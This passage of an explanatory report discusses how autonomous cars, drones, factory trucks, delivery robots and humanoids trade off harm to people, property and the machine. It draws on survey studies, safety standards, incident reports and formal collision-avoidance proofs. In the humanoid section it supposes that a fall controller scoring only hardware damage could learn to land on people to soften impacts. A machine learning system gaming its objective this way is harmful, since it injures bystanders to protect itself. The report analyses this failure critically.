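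In the bollard case from the start of this report, the child might die and the passenger might be bruised, so the child's claim is far stronger and the car hits the bollard. If both might die, the choice depends on their valences. A designer who accepts the argument from consent can give pedestrians the higher valence, one who believes in a carrier's duty can give it to the passenger, and one who counts lives equally can give both the same valence. Evans and colleagues deliberately leave this open because they want a method that can accommodate several moral positions and help test which of them the public will accept.

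So the theory lets people express their disagreement through the valences they choose, but it doesn't resolve it. Some choices are also legally doubtful. Valences could reflect age or profession, but Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the German commission's ban on using personal features would leave little more than categories such as cyclist and pedestrian. A higher valence for passengers would be hard to reconcile with the EU clause on protecting life outside the vehicle.

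The theory is less convincing on how the number of people at risk should count. Evans and colleagues compare claims one person at a time and rule out adding them together, so ten pedestrians facing death do not have a stronger claim than one passenger facing death. But they also want the car to satisfy as many claims as possible, which seems to make numbers count after all. Which rule takes priority matters because saving more people is one of the few things that survey participants consistently want.

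### What people approve and what they would buy

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of Americans between June and November 2015. In the first, 76% of the 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated how cars should be programmed on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85.

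They were less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with another person, sometimes a family member, in a car heading towards 10 or 20 pedestrians. On average, they still rated sacrificing the passengers as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would do so was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth, 267 people divided 100 points among different algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a program for other people's cars, and 33 as a program to buy.

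Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Everyone is safer if all cars minimise casualties, but each buyer is even safer in a car that puts its passengers first while the others minimise casualties. Governments often deal with such problems by imposing the same rule on everyone, as with vaccination for schoolchildren, but the participants disliked that idea too. In the fifth survey, average support for a law requiring the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when it would save ten lives. In the sixth, with 393 people, the median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

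These figures are good evidence that people judge differently as citizens and as customers, but much weaker evidence about sales. The participants had just pictured a car killing them, in some cases with their child beside them, which car buyers don't normally do. None of them could buy such a car, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes so early in a public debate might not last. Robotaxi passengers also face a different choice, because they choose a ride of perhaps ten minutes and never buy the car.

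People may also object to a machine making the decision, whatever it decides. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports one experiment on sacrificing a pedestrian, with 254 participants, and another on sacrificing the driver, with 269. In both, participants preferred to leave the decision to a human driver.

### One passenger against one pedestrian

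Most people find it easy to choose between ten lives and one. A choice between one passenger and one bystander better tests whether people count them equally, and the answers depend on the question asked. In the second survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, with 451 participants, only 23% on average approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

Results from the Moral Machine suggest the opposite. This website showed visitors pairs of pictures of a car with failed brakes and asked which outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports almost 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors at once, including the victims' age, sex and number. To isolate the effect of being inside the car, Awad and colleagues used only scenarios that set passengers against pedestrians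 and had no crossing signals, because only pedestrians can cross illegally.

Visitors preferred to spare the pedestrians, to about the same extent in all three cultural groups of countries that the analysis identified. But the preference was weak, and Awad and colleagues thought it too weak to be of much use for policy. The preference for sparing the young was far stronger. When young and old were on opposite sides, the young were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared. The visitors also selected themselves, so they don't represent their countries, but there were so many of them that the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

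Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, reduced the scenario to one passenger and one pedestrian. They asked participants to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and gave them either five or thirty seconds to decide. Excluding people who answered outside the time limits left 609 responses. Participants given five seconds sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, and those given thirty did so 36.5% of the time. Participants who imagined being the passenger still mostly chose to sacrifice the passenger, but they sacrificed the pedestrian 32.4% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those who imagined being the pedestrian.

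In a follow-up, Frank and colleagues ruled out the explanation that people simply prefer the car to swerve. They reversed the scenario so that the car would hit a barrier and kill its passenger unless it turned, and participants' choices hardly changed. In another follow-up, which bears on the argument from consent, removing the passenger's agency roughly doubled the odds that a participant would sacrifice the pedestrian. That fits the idea that people give passengers less protection partly because passengers have some control over the risk, although the study was small and the estimate is imprecise.

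All of these studies made people choose a victim. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain and gave roughly half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. The answers of people who weren't given that option resembled the Moral Machine's. Among those who were, equal treatment was the most common answer to every question, including the one about passengers and pedestrians, except whether to save more people or fewer.

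The Moral Machine researchers, whose method had been criticized, objected in a published reply that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third, which made equality sound harmless. Their own test avoided this problem. After the dilemmas, 585,531 visitors used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, and the most common position on the slider between passengers and pedestrians was the middle. Together with Bigman and Gray's survey, this suggests that most people have no firm view that either side should come first when the numbers are equal.

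Later work has done little to change this. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, a laboratory study with 34 participants, again found a preference for sacrificing passengers, but it used the same kind of forced choice.

Language models answer differently. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, put Moral Machine scenarios to several models, and all of them tended to spare the passengers. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations and found that larger models come closer to the human answers. A tenfold increase in size closed about 21% of the distance. That distance combines all nine factors, so a model can get closer to the human answers overall and still favour the passengers. Anyone planning to use a language model to help drive a car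 should check for this preference separately.

### Rare dilemmas and everyday risk

Many engineers and philosophers think the exercise is misleading. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* calls the dilemma in its starkest form "thankfully rare", and Menon and Alexander agree, adding that much of the public discussion assumes engineering abilities that cars don't have. The Moral Machine specifies exactly who everyone is and who will die, while a real car has only an unclear shape, a probability that it is a person, and a rough estimate of what will happen if it swerves. Borenstein and colleagues worry that the puzzle distracts from larger questions, such as how different automated systems will interact on the same road. The time engineers spend deciding whom a car should hit might also do more good if they spent it improving the brakes.

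Awad and colleagues reply that society needs to agree on a rule however rare the cases are. They add that nobody knows how rare they are, because drivers who die can't report a dilemma and those who survive may not have noticed one. This is a fair reason to have a rule, but a poor one for spending much of the budget on it or designing the rest of the car around it.

Their stronger reply is that a car constantly divides risk among the people around it, even when nobody has to be hurt. Menon and Alexander describe a car driving between a small car on its left and a truck on its right. Keeping closer to the small car is safer for the middle car's passengers, because a collision with a small car would hurt them less than one with a truck. Keeping closer to the truck is safer for other people, because the truck's driver would probably come out of a collision unharmed. The two positions may differ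 by 20 centimetres, which no passenger would notice.

Over a large fleet such differences add up. Imagine that a company's cars overtake cyclists 100 million times a year on roads with a concrete barrier down the middle. In their normal position the cars seriously injure 20 cyclists a year, and five passengers are hurt when cars hit the barrier. If the cars moved 30 centimetres further from the cyclists, ten cyclists and eight passengers would be hurt instead. A company that counts everyone equally should move its cars over, since ten fewer cyclists and only three more passengers would be hurt. A company that counts each passenger as four people would leave them where they are, because the three extra passengers would count as twelve people. The weight given to passengers affects who gets hurt even though no car in this invented example has to choose between hitting a cyclist and hitting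 the barrier.

Speed and following distance are different, because slowing down usually makes everyone safer. The passenger loses only time and sometimes a little comfort. None of the three views gives the passenger much support here. A carrier's duty to keep passengers safe doesn't include getting them home two minutes earlier by passing a school at full speed, and counting all lives equally doesn't mean weighing minutes against lives. This is probably the most common conflict between passengers and bystanders, and it is also the one where putting bystanders first is easiest to defend.

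Makers can also shift the burden to bystanders without changing the driving software. One proposal would have cyclists carry electronic devices that make them easier for self-driving cars to detect. Borenstein and colleagues accept that this could help, but they object to making people outside the car responsible for adapting to it. They also expect some people to forget the device or go without, and designers who relied on it might then build cars that are worse at detecting those people. A cyclist whose device had a flat battery would be in more danger than before, without having agreed to the risk.

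## How does the order work for robots that carry nobody?

With nobody aboard, there is no dispute about passengers, and the order becomes people first, then other people's property, then the machine. Few engineers object to that in principle, but it is hard to find an action that puts people first and is always available to the machine. A factory truck can stop, but a drone needs power to stop in mid-air, and a walking robot falls over if it loses power.

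### Drones and the energy of a fall

If a drone stops obeying its controls, the operator can shut down its motors, which engineers call flight termination. The drone then drops more or less where it is instead of flying on into a crowd or an airport. Termination usually wrecks the drone, which a rule that puts the machine last would accept. But a 2-kilogram drone that lands at 15 metres per second has 225 joules of kinetic energy, so termination endangers anyone directly below.

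With a parachute that slows it to 5 metres per second, the same drone lands with 25 joules of kinetic energy, but nobody can steer it during the descent. From a height of 60 metres the descent takes 12 seconds, and a wind of 5 metres per second carries the drone 60 metres sideways. A drone close to the ground may also land before the parachute opens. If some power remains, steering the drone to an empty pond may be safer.

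For some flights in built-up areas, the European Union's 2019 drone regulation requires a termination device that works independently of the autopilot, since a faulty autopilot can't be trusted to switch itself off. The device must force the drone down, prevent it from moving sideways under power, and soften the impact.

Other rules limit the harm a drone would do if it hit somebody. American law generally bans flying small drones over people. According to Rupprecht Law, the exceptions are people taking part in the operation and people protected by a roof or a stationary vehicle. Flying over anyone else requires a drone that qualifies for one of four categories. Category 1 has a weight limit of 250 grams, according to MTSU's *Task E. Operations Over People*. For Category 2, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that a drone's impact injure a person less than a rigid object transferring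 11 foot-pounds of energy would. The figure for Category 3 is 25 foot-pounds, according to *Category 3 operations* in the eCFR, a continuously updated online copy of federal regulations. Category 4 is for drones that have an airworthiness certificate, as larger aircraft do.

| Class of drone | Limit | Flight over people not involved |
|---|---|---|
| US Category 1 | 250 g, and no exposed rotors that would cut skin | Allowed, with extra conditions over crowds |
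| US Category 2 | Injury below that from 15 joules (11 foot-pounds), and no exposed rotors that would cut skin | Allowed, with extra conditions over crowds |
| US Category 3 | Injury below that from 34 joules (25 foot-pounds), and no exposed rotors that would cut skin | Only in passing, or over a closed site where everyone knows of the flight; never over crowds |
| EU class C0 | Under 250 g | Allowed, but never over crowds |
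| EU class C1 | Under 900 g, or under 80 joules transmitted to a person's head | Only if unexpected, and as briefly as possible |

The American limits are strict. A rigid 1-kilogram object reaches 15 joules by falling 1.5 metres and 34 joules by falling 3.5 metres. A heavier drone can still qualify if it crumples on impact, because the limit applies to the injury, not to the drone's own energy. If the 2-kilogram drone under its parachute were rigid and passed on all its energy, its 25 joules would qualify it for Category 3. It would need a canopy about two thirds larger to qualify for Category 2.

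The European figure of 80 joules is much higher, but a pilot may not plan to fly a C1 drone over people who aren't involved. Europe also requires class C2 drones, which weigh up to 4 kilograms, to stay at least 30 metres from such people, or 5 metres in a mode that limits their speed to 3 metres per second.

All these limits are hard constraints, because no delivery is valuable enough to excuse exceeding them. They limit how severe an injury can be, so they allow a bruise. They also have a large gap, because eCFR's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) excludes air carrier operations from the American small-drone rules, and delivery companies such as Wing and Zipline have flown as certified air carriers. The 34-joule limit may therefore not apply to the delivery drone over the street festival, and the crowd's protection would then depend on the conditions the regulator attached to that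 company's approval.

### Factory trucks and robot arms

Driverless factory trucks come closest to following a plain rule against hitting anyone. A laser scanner near the floor monitors the area ahead. The truck slows down when someone enters the outer part of this area. If they enter the inner part, a dedicated safety circuit triggers a protective stop, whatever the navigation software is doing. For the truck, stopping only means delivering its pallet late.

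The international standard for these trucks, ISO 3691-4, specifies two cylinders for testing the scanner. One is 20 centimetres thick and lies across the truck's path, roughly like a person on the floor, and the other is 7 centimetres thick and stands upright, roughly like a leg. When a truck has to switch off detection, for instance to drive up against a rack, its speed may not exceed 0.3 metres per second. At that speed a 2-tonne truck has only 90 joules of kinetic energy, but it can still crush somebody against the rack because the speed limit doesn't restrict how hard the motor pushes.

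The scanner also has to detect the person. Kim (2017), in *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots*, gives the example of a robot whose blind spots hide someone lying on the floor. Kim assumes that some collisions will always happen, and therefore designs robots to handle contact well. One of them, a 40-kilogram wheeled base called Trikey, uses torque sensors in its wheel drives to estimate the direction of contact when it bumps into a person. It then corrects its heading.

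A robot arm that shares a workbench with people would get little done if it stopped whenever a hand came near, so the standards permit light contact and limit its force and pressure. The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since incorporated into its main standard for industrial robot applications. They are based largely on experiments in which researchers in Mainz pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt.

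The limit for steady pressure, such as a robot arm pinning a hand to a table, is 140 newtons on the hand or the chest, about the weight of 14 kilograms. The limit doubles to 280 newtons for a brief knock, when the body part can move away. Designers must prevent contact with the face and skull wherever they reasonably can.

A designer can convert a force limit into a speed limit. The specification treats the body part as a spring of stiffness *k*. The energy of the impact, ½*μv*², goes into compressing the spring, which stores *F*²/(2*k*) at peak force *F*. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

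*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*(body part) + 1/*m*(robot)

Suppose the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 10 kilograms. The specification gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, so *μ* is 8 kilograms and the arm may move at up to 0.63 metres per second. A hand is stiffer, at 75 newtons per millimetre, but has an effective mass of only 0.6 kilograms and is easily pushed aside, so the limit is 1.36 metres per second. An arm that could hit either must keep to the lower limit. If it has a sharp edge, the separate pressure limit may require an even lower speed.

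This constraint is as strict as "never hit anyone", but it still lets the robot work. It does depend on the experiment having tested the right people. Healthy adults' pain thresholds are a reasonable guide for a factory, but a much weaker one for a nursing home or a kitchen with a toddler in it.

Stopping can also come too late to help. If a robot arm stops while pressing on someone's hand, the hand stays trapped, so workers need a way to move the arm without power.

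Kim goes further than any of these standards in putting the machine last, by having a robot risk damage to itself to protect a person. The robot estimates the probability that a moving object will hit someone, works out which parts of its body can reach the object's path in time, and blocks it. In experiments, a humanoid upper body intercepted objects with its upper arm, forearm and shoulder. Blocking a runaway trolley heading for someone's back is plainly a good use of a robot, but a robot that misjudged the trolley's path could swing an arm at someone who was in no danger. Kim also requires that intervening be ethically right.

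### Pavement robots that stop in the way

Stopping can be unsafe even for a delivery robot, which is slow, light and stable. On 12 September 2025, in West Hollywood, a Serve Robotics robot repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter. As he accelerated to get round it, the robot stopped suddenly and he ran into it. In Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), the company explained that the robot had got in his way because of its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and giving way to them. The robot had then sensed a pedestrian close by and come to a full stop, "which is considered its fail-safe state". Chaney said that his scooter had malfunctioned since. He also said that the robot had backed into him after the collision, according to Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films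 delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*.

Engineers call a machine passively safe if it is guaranteed to be at rest whenever a collision happens. By Serve's account, the robot met that condition, yet it still caused the collision. A stronger guarantee, passive friendly safety, also requires the machine to leave others enough room to stop. A scooter moving at 6 km/h covers 1.7 metres in the second its rider might take to react, so it would hit a robot that cut in one metre ahead and stopped.

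Where the robot stops also matters. A robot 60 centimetres wide that stops in the middle of a 1.5-metre pavement leaves 45 centimetres on each side, enough for someone on foot to squeeze through but too narrow for a wheelchair. If it stops at the edge, it leaves 90 centimetres, enough for most wheelchairs. Stopping at the edge is no worse for the robot, but software that only requires it to stop doesn't distinguish between the two positions.

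Several robots can block a pavement without any of them touching anyone. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes a cluster of Coco robots that all rerouted at once as they left their station. This was a nuisance for a runner, but it could have forced someone in a wheelchair into the road.

On 26 October 2026 a Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light, and a city bus braked sharply. Standing passengers fell and up to nine were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), although the robot hit none of them. The bus still hit the robot. BRF's *Estland*, a German-language news report, says the robot was flung across the road and then left the scene. The city's transport company suggested that leaving might be an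 offence. Starship replied that its telemetry showed the robot at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Starship blamed the misread signal on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the traffic lights, and it routed its robots away from the junction.

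The bus driver was right to brake hard, having only a moment to decide about a small shape on a dark road that might have been a dog or a child. The order of protection alone would have required the bus to brake gently and run the robot over, because a passenger's wrist matters more than a robot. The European rules for driverless shuttles follow similar logic, assuming hard braking with standing passengers aboard only when a pedestrian or cyclist is in the way. But people will brake for a robot whatever its priority, so the robot must be responsible for not putting them in that position. If it can't read a signal confidently, it should wait on the pavement.

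Such mistakes may be very rare per crossing. But Starship's fleet of 2,700 robots makes 100,000 road crossings a day, according to estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*. A mistake that happened once in ten million crossings would still happen about every hundred days.

A light robot can also do more harm than its own energy suggests, because it can knock someone over. At 6 km/h, a 40-kilogram robot carries about 56 joules. A standing adult who topples over releases around ten times as much from their own weight, so an energy limit like the one for drones would not address the main danger. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) describes a lawsuit in Arizona over such a fall, in which a parking attendant alleges that a Starship robot knocked her to the ground in 2023. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident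 With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she is 73 and also alleges that the robot kept ramming her as she tried to get up. No court has yet established what happened.

Property comes second in the order, and the robots have had trouble avoiding glass. In March 2026 a Serve robot shattered a Chicago bus shelter and scattered glass across the pavement after all three of its sensor systems failed to detect the wall, according to the AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics delivery robot*. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) reports similar damage in Valence and no reported injuries in either city. A rule against collisions can't stop a robot from hitting an obstacle it doesn't detect, and someone could have been leaning against the other side of the glass.

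GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* quotes Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, defending the robots after the Chicago crash by arguing that each of their trips replaces one by car. This is a serious argument, since a car can kill people in ways that a 40-kilogram robot at walking pace can't, though some of those deliveries would otherwise have gone by bicycle. But replacing cars with robots moves risk from the road to the pavement, where people like Chaney had no delivery traffic to deal with before. Chicago has about 100 of these robots, and its pilot programme ends in May 2027 unless the city council acts.

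### Humanoids and the danger of switching off

Suppose a warehouse worker sees a humanoid robot walking towards a colleague and hits the emergency stop. On most industrial machines, this cuts the power, either immediately or once the machine has halted. A factory truck stands still without power, but the humanoid collapses, possibly onto the colleague.

A robot 1.7 metres tall that weighs 60 kilograms and topples like a rigid pole releases about 500 joules, and its head reaches the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. Anyone underneath would take only part of that energy, but for comparison, the American limit for a Category 3 drone is equivalent to 34 joules. To avoid falling, the robot could stop walking and balance with the power on, or kneel before switching off. Both options need working motors, battery and software, and a fault in one of these may be the reason for the stop.

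Distance is the simplest protection. If people stay well beyond the robot's height plus the reach of its arms, it can fall in any direction without hitting them. But keeping that distance rules out much of what people want humanoids for, such as handing over a tool or helping someone out of a chair.

Researchers have therefore tried to control where the robot lands. *Safe Fall* (Yun, Goswami and Sakagami, 2009), which was supported by Honda's American research institute, starts from the fact that a toppling robot tips over an edge of the area its feet cover. Taking a step moves and turns that edge, which changes the direction of the fall. Swinging the limbs redistributes the robot's mass and turns the fall a little further. The later controller by Goswami and colleagues, which steered a small robot away from dolls, applies the order of protection as a hard constraint, because it rules out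 directions with people in them before it considers damage to the robot.

More recent work has mostly focused on protecting the robot's hardware. Even *A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism* (2016), which describes a robot seated opposite a child, treats limiting hardware damage as a priority in a fall because the robots are expensive. It also cites the research on avoiding harm to people, and describes a fall as unlikely because the robot is sitting down.

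SafeFall, the fall controller by Meng and colleagues, gives high weights to the head and hands based on what they cost to replace and how much the robot needs them. Its formula includes repair cost but omits bystanders, so it protects a machine that is supposed to come last, even though nobody ranked the robot above a bystander. It protects the hardware very well. On a full-size Unitree G1 humanoid, it cut peak contact forces by 68.3% and peak joint torques by 78.4% compared with unprotected falls, and eliminated 99.3% of collisions involving fragile parts.

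*Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why a robot shouldn't just copy the way people fall. People protect the head and neck first and may sacrifice an arm, relying on soft tissue that heals. A metal robot absorbs the blow less well and can't heal, so the researchers let it explore many ways of falling and learn the one that damages it least. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) trains a single controller to prevent falls, soften them and get up again. Preventing falls also helps bystanders.

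Softening a robot's falls may not protect bystanders. If a formula counts only the forces on the robot, landing on a person would improve the score, because a person is softer than a concrete floor and would reduce the peak force. SafeFall can't aim for people because it can't sense them, but a controller with cameras and the same formula could learn to land on people to cushion its falls.

One fix is to add a penalty for hitting people, but it would have to be large. SafeFall multiplies impacts on the robot's head by 1,000, so with a modest penalty the robot could still fall on a child's foot to protect its cameras. Goswami and colleagues rule out occupied directions first, which avoids having to weigh harm to people against damage to the robot. Their approach needs a fallback for when people are on every side, and it needs enough time for the robot to change the direction of its fall. Meng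 and colleagues trained their fall predictor to recognise the last 100 milliseconds before impact, which they treat as the minimum for reliable detection. With only that much warning, a robot might tuck in its head, but it could hardly complete a step.

Robots may also fall more often if each fall costs less to repair. Meng and colleagues expect their system to allow more aggressive experiments and speed up the use of humanoids in the real world. If a company accepts twice as many falls because each one costs a tenth as much to repair, its repair bill drops by four fifths, but people nearby are exposed to twice as many falls.

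Padding avoids some of these problems because it works without power and without detecting who is nearby. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports tests of a humanoid with soft protective coverings, including a loss of power mid-dance and a drop from a second floor. The robot was also trained to turn as it fell so that the padded parts landed first, and it survived repeated falls without structural damage. The same padding should soften a blow to a person, but a 60-kilogram robot could still injure someone it fell on.

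No finished standard specifically covers robots that need active control to stay balanced. BSI, the British standards body, says the standard for driverless trucks excludes industrial robots that balance actively, the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in factories. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap by covering robots that actively balance and, as ISO puts it, "could become unstable in the absence of power". By June 2026 it was a committee draft, and national bodies were commenting on it. Novanta, a components company that takes part in the drafting, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. Publication is therefore likely around mid-2028.

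Even then, the standard will apply only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access. For homes, shops and hospitals, the draft points to other standards, such as ISO 13482, the existing standard for service robots. The first rules written specifically for machines that fall over when switched off will therefore protect trained workers, but not customers, patients or children at home.

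## How does a machine obey an absolute no-collision rule?

To obey a rule against collisions, a machine has to check each movement before making it. Suppose a delivery robot is rolling along a pavement at 1 metre per second towards a woman who is standing still. Several times a second, its planner goes through these steps:

1. Work out everywhere the woman could be over the next moment, however unlikely. If she can walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, then after half a second she could be anywhere within 75 centimetres of where she was.
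2. List the movements the robot could make, such as speeding up or turning left, and add a full stop to the end of each.
3. Discard every movement in which the robot could touch her before coming to rest.
4. Choose freely among the others, by speed, comfort or battery use.
5. If there are no others, brake.

Braking is safe as a last resort because the planner accepted the robot's previous movement only after checking that a full stop could safely follow it. That stop is still available. If the robot starts at rest and makes only movements that pass this check, it will always be able to stop safely.

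*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) analyses a well-known planner of this kind, the dynamic window algorithm. The algorithm removes every combination of speed and turning rate from which the robot couldn't stop in time, then picks the remaining one that makes the most progress. The paper proves that all the remaining combinations are safe, so nobody has to verify how the robot chooses among them, even if a neural network does the choosing.

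### When a collision is already certain

A machine is in an inevitable collision state if it will eventually hit something whatever it does next, an idea introduced in *Inevitable collision states*. *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a robotic vehicle moving at 100 km/h, 2 metres from a large wall. The vehicle hasn't yet broken a rule that only forbids touching the wall, but it can no longer avoid breaking it. If it can brake at 8 m/s² and can't steer round the wall, it had to start braking at least 48 metres away. At 20 km/h, it could have stopped in less than 2 metres. A hard constraint therefore has to forbid inevitable collision states as well as collisions, and there are far more of these states at high speed.

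Finding all such states is difficult because the definition covers every future movement of the machine and of everyone near it. Most approximations either forbid too much or give no proper guarantee, according to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, which ensured permanent safety in only two special cases. *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis* (Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues, 2014) calculated whole sets of reachable positions, which avoids the gaps left by testing a sample of commands. Its example algorithm was for stationary surroundings.

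Planners usually simplify the problem by checking only whether the machine can brake to a stop without hitting anything. If it can, a collision isn't inevitable. This check rejects some states from which the machine could have swerved to safety, but that only makes it more cautious. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in mid-air, so it needs a different way out, such as a circle it can keep flying. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) requires at least one flyable path that never enters a forbidden state.

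Other people can also put a machine in this position. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) points out that if a driver swerves abruptly into the machine's path, every available movement may end in a collision. Any guarantee of avoiding moving obstacles therefore depends on how the designer assumes those obstacles can move.

### Three guarantees and what they assume

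Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to establish several guarantees for wheeled robots. Static safety means the robot never hits anything stationary. For moving obstacles, passive safety means the robot is at rest in any collision, and passive friendly safety means it also leaves others room to stop. The table shows the distance each guarantee requires in an example worked out below.

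| Guarantee | What the designer assumes about obstacles | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | They never move | 0.6 m |
| Passive safety | A top speed | 2.0 m |
| Passive friendly safety | A top speed, a longest reaction time and a weakest braking | 5.1 m |

For passive safety, the robot may accelerate or choose a new course only if its distance from the obstacle is greater than

*v*²/(2*b*) + *Vv*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *ε*(*v* + *V*))

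Here *v* is the robot's speed, *b* its braking deceleration, *A* its maximum acceleration, *ε* its longest reaction time and *V* the obstacle's top speed. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far the obstacle can advance during that braking. The rest allows for the reaction time, when the robot may still be accelerating, and for the extra braking this requires.

Suppose a robot is moving at 1 m/s near people who walk at up to 1.5 m/s. It brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at up to 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.1 seconds. The three terms are then 0.25, 0.75 and 0.38 metres, for a total of 1.38 metres. About 70% of this is the distance a person might walk while the robot is stopping.

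To keep the algebra simple, the proof uses the larger of the distances along two fixed axes. Someone 1.96 metres away on the diagonal is only 1.38 metres away along each axis. A robot that measures straight-line distance therefore has to multiply the formula's result by √2, which gives about 2 metres. *SafeGuardPF* (Rodrigues da Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2016) applied this version of the formula to a real wheeled robot, solving it for the highest safe speed at each moment. With the values above, a robot 1 metre from the nearest person could travel at up to 0.47 m/s.

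Passive safety does more to limit the robot's fault than to prevent injury. A cyclist who rides into a stationary robot at 20 km/h can still be hurt. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that a passively safe robot can "go kamikaze" by stopping where others can't avoid it. The delivery robot in West Hollywood did something similar when it stopped in front of Mark Chaney's scooter.

The guarantee protects pedestrians most, since a stopped car can do little harm to someone who walks into it. Cyclists and motorcyclists carry much more kinetic energy, so they can still be hurt if they hit a stopped car.

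Passive friendly safety adds the obstacle's own stopping distance to the formula. If a scooter moves at 1.5 m/s and its rider takes a second to react and then brakes at 1.5 m/s², it travels another 1.5 metres during the reaction and 0.75 metres while braking. The total is 3.63 metres, or 5.1 in a straight line. This guarantee requires more information about other people, and it doesn't protect someone who reacts more slowly than the designer assumed. If the rider could have stopped and didn't, Mitsch and colleagues blame the rider and still count the robot as safe.

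### What a car may assume about other drivers

Passive safety would make ordinary driving impossible. Suppose two cars approach each other, each at 50 km/h, and one brakes at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. If the other might turn towards it at any moment, the formula requires a gap of about 50 metres, even without allowing for any acceleration, so the cars could never pass each other on a normal street.

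In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, proposed a less demanding rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They point out that a car surrounded by others can't stop them from crashing into it, and that forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot". RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a collision and can make up for other people's reasonable mistakes.

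The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model expresses five common-sense driving rules mathematically. A driver shouldn't run into the vehicle in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way, and should take care where visibility is poor. The fifth rule requires the car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another, even when it is in the right.

For a car behind another on the same road, the minimum safe distance is

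*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *u* the front car's. The rear car responds within *ρ* seconds, accelerates by at most *a* until then, and afterwards brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *B*. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

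Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with *ρ* at half a second, *a* at 2 m/s², *b* at 4 m/s² and *B* at 8 m/s². The safe distance is 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1, or about 23 metres. If the object ahead is stationary, the last term disappears. *Hermes Seal* (2026) leaves out both that term and the acceleration, and gives 25.6 metres for a car travelling at 30 mph that takes a second to respond.

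When the gap becomes smaller than *d*, the rear car has *ρ* seconds to react. It must then brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or the car stops. Once stopped, it may not set off while the gap is too small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this procedure never hits the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. With several vehicles nearby, the car calculates the highest acceleration that is safe relative to each one and uses the lowest of these values.

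A car also needs room at its sides. According to *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), RSS treats two vehicles as dangerously placed only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so cars in adjacent lanes can drive side by side. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the proof for the lengthwise direction with a theorem prover and generated code from the model so that researchers could look for counterexamples in simulation.

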